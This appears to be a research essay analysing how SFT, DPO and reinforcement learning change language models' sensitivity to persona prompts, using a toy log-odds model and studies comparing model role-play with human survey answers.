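SFT changed which attributes matter, whereas DPO mostly strengthened all their effects by a similar factor. This could be because a small change is easier to describe with one multiplier, and in Tülu 3, DPO changed the effects much less than SFT did. But that can't explain OLMo 3, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, barely changed the effects in any of the three models.

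DPO made OLMo 3's persona effects 1.8 times as large, but in steering experiments on the same base model, it roughly halved the effect of the base model's vectors for evil and impoliteness. DPO could easily make a model more likely to answer as a retired potter and less likely to be cruel, because preference training penalises the behaviour those vectors represent, while most of Zhou and colleagues' personas are harmless. The personas were also set by prompts, which are instructions that post-training teaches a model to follow, whereas steering changes the activations directly.

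### A narrower default with a stronger response

A single change can make a model's default answers more consistent and also increase the effect of personas. Suppose a base model's log odds of choosing option A are 0.4 without a persona and −0.4 with a certain persona. The model chooses A 60% of the time by default and 40% in character. If post-training triples all log odds, these figures become 77% and 23%. The variance of the default answers, $p(1-p)$, falls from 0.24 to 0.18, so repeated answers agree more often. The effect of the persona on the log odds rises from 0.8 to 2.4.

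This kind of sharpening would fit the DPO results fairly well. It may also explain much of the largest average increase, in which case "five times as responsive" would partly mean more confident about everything. It can't explain everything, because SFT changed the attributes unevenly and post-trained models also gave the highest probability to the wrong answers on Psych-201.

The rest may come from what the training teaches. Example conversations show a consistent assistant that does what users ask, which sometimes includes playing a character. A model could learn from this both to have a more definite default character and to follow instructions about its character more closely. Lu and colleagues mapped 275 characters using chat models, which could evidently still play many of them.

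A few results from the emotion study suggest what this looks like in finished models. Telling a model to be high in openness changed only 4% of the combinations of emotion and rating scale, while telling it to be low in openness changed 47%. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that the default is already open. The neuroticism results fit this pattern less well, because chat models describe themselves as calm, yet telling them to be calm changed about as many ratings as telling them to be anxious. Personas from five countries, including Japan and Nigeria, made no detectable difference. The study did not test personas on base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused this lack of effect.

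A one-line persona is also much simpler than a whole character. When Zhou and colleagues edited a single trait in a full biographical profile, the trait's effect in base models was only 2 to 10% as large as when it appeared alone. A chat model that reacts strongly to "You accept moderate risk" may still portray a complicated person badly.

### What answers reveal about activations

A gain of 3 could have several causes inside the model. In a simplified version of the toy model, the log odds of a rude answer are $w$ times the first coordinate of the activation. With $w = 0.1$, characters at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) differ by 0.6 in log odds. Post-training could triple this difference by moving the characters to (9, 0) and (−9, 0), or by leaving them in place and raising $w$ to 0.3. It could also move them closer together, to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and raise $w$ to 0.9. The persona effect would then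 triple while the characters' activations shrank to a third of their old range.

Large persona effects therefore don't rule out compression. They are evidence against complete disconnection, because the information in the persona statement must still affect the answer. But the post-trained model might represent that information along a different direction from the one the base model used, and we can't tell from the effects whether it does.

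Gains are also a poor way to look for new characters. If an attribute has no effect on a base model but affects its chat model, no gain can describe the change, because any multiple of zero is zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The emotion study has a similar one, since its "representations" are sets of ratings rather than activations.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by recording activations while a model processes Zhou and colleagues' prompts. They could then measure the distance between two personas' activations, divided by the scatter across questions, before and after each training stage. If DPO tripled the persona effects but did not change this ratio, the change would be in how later layers use the difference between the personas.

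### Responsive models and real people

A model that reacts more to a persona does not necessarily portray that kind of person better. Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with those of different groups in American opinion surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the post-trained version responded more to personas but matched people's answers less well. The worst case was Qwen2.5, where the chat model's loss was 1.41 higher than the base model's in natural-log units. This means the chat model gave people's actual answers roughly a quarter of the probability that the base model gave them ($e^{-1.41} \approx 0.24$).

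Most of this was overconfidence. When the researchers divided each model's log odds by one constant, chosen to fit human answers, the disadvantage of using the more responsive version almost disappeared. But dividing by a positive constant can't change which group is more likely to say yes. On four other survey dimensions, the post-trained models got the direction of the difference between two groups right only 57 to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. The base models did about as badly, at 54 to 70%. Post-training made a significant difference only in Llama 3.1, which improved.

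Questionnaires can make role-play look better than it is. Song and colleagues gave seven chat models short demographic personas, such as being over 80 or right-wing, and compared the changes in their values with real differences between groups in a European survey. On the main values questionnaire, the changes were fairly similar in direction to the human differences, with an average cosine of 0.60, but about three times too large relative to the spread of the values. When values were measured from realistic replies instead, the average cosine was −0.03. Han and colleagues found a similar gap between questionnaire scores and behavior. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

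Adding details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses to the transcripts in Psych-201 did not help much either. Binz and colleagues found that these details changed the accuracy of predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, in both base and chat models. The details may have made little difference because the transcripts already showed how each person had behaved so far.
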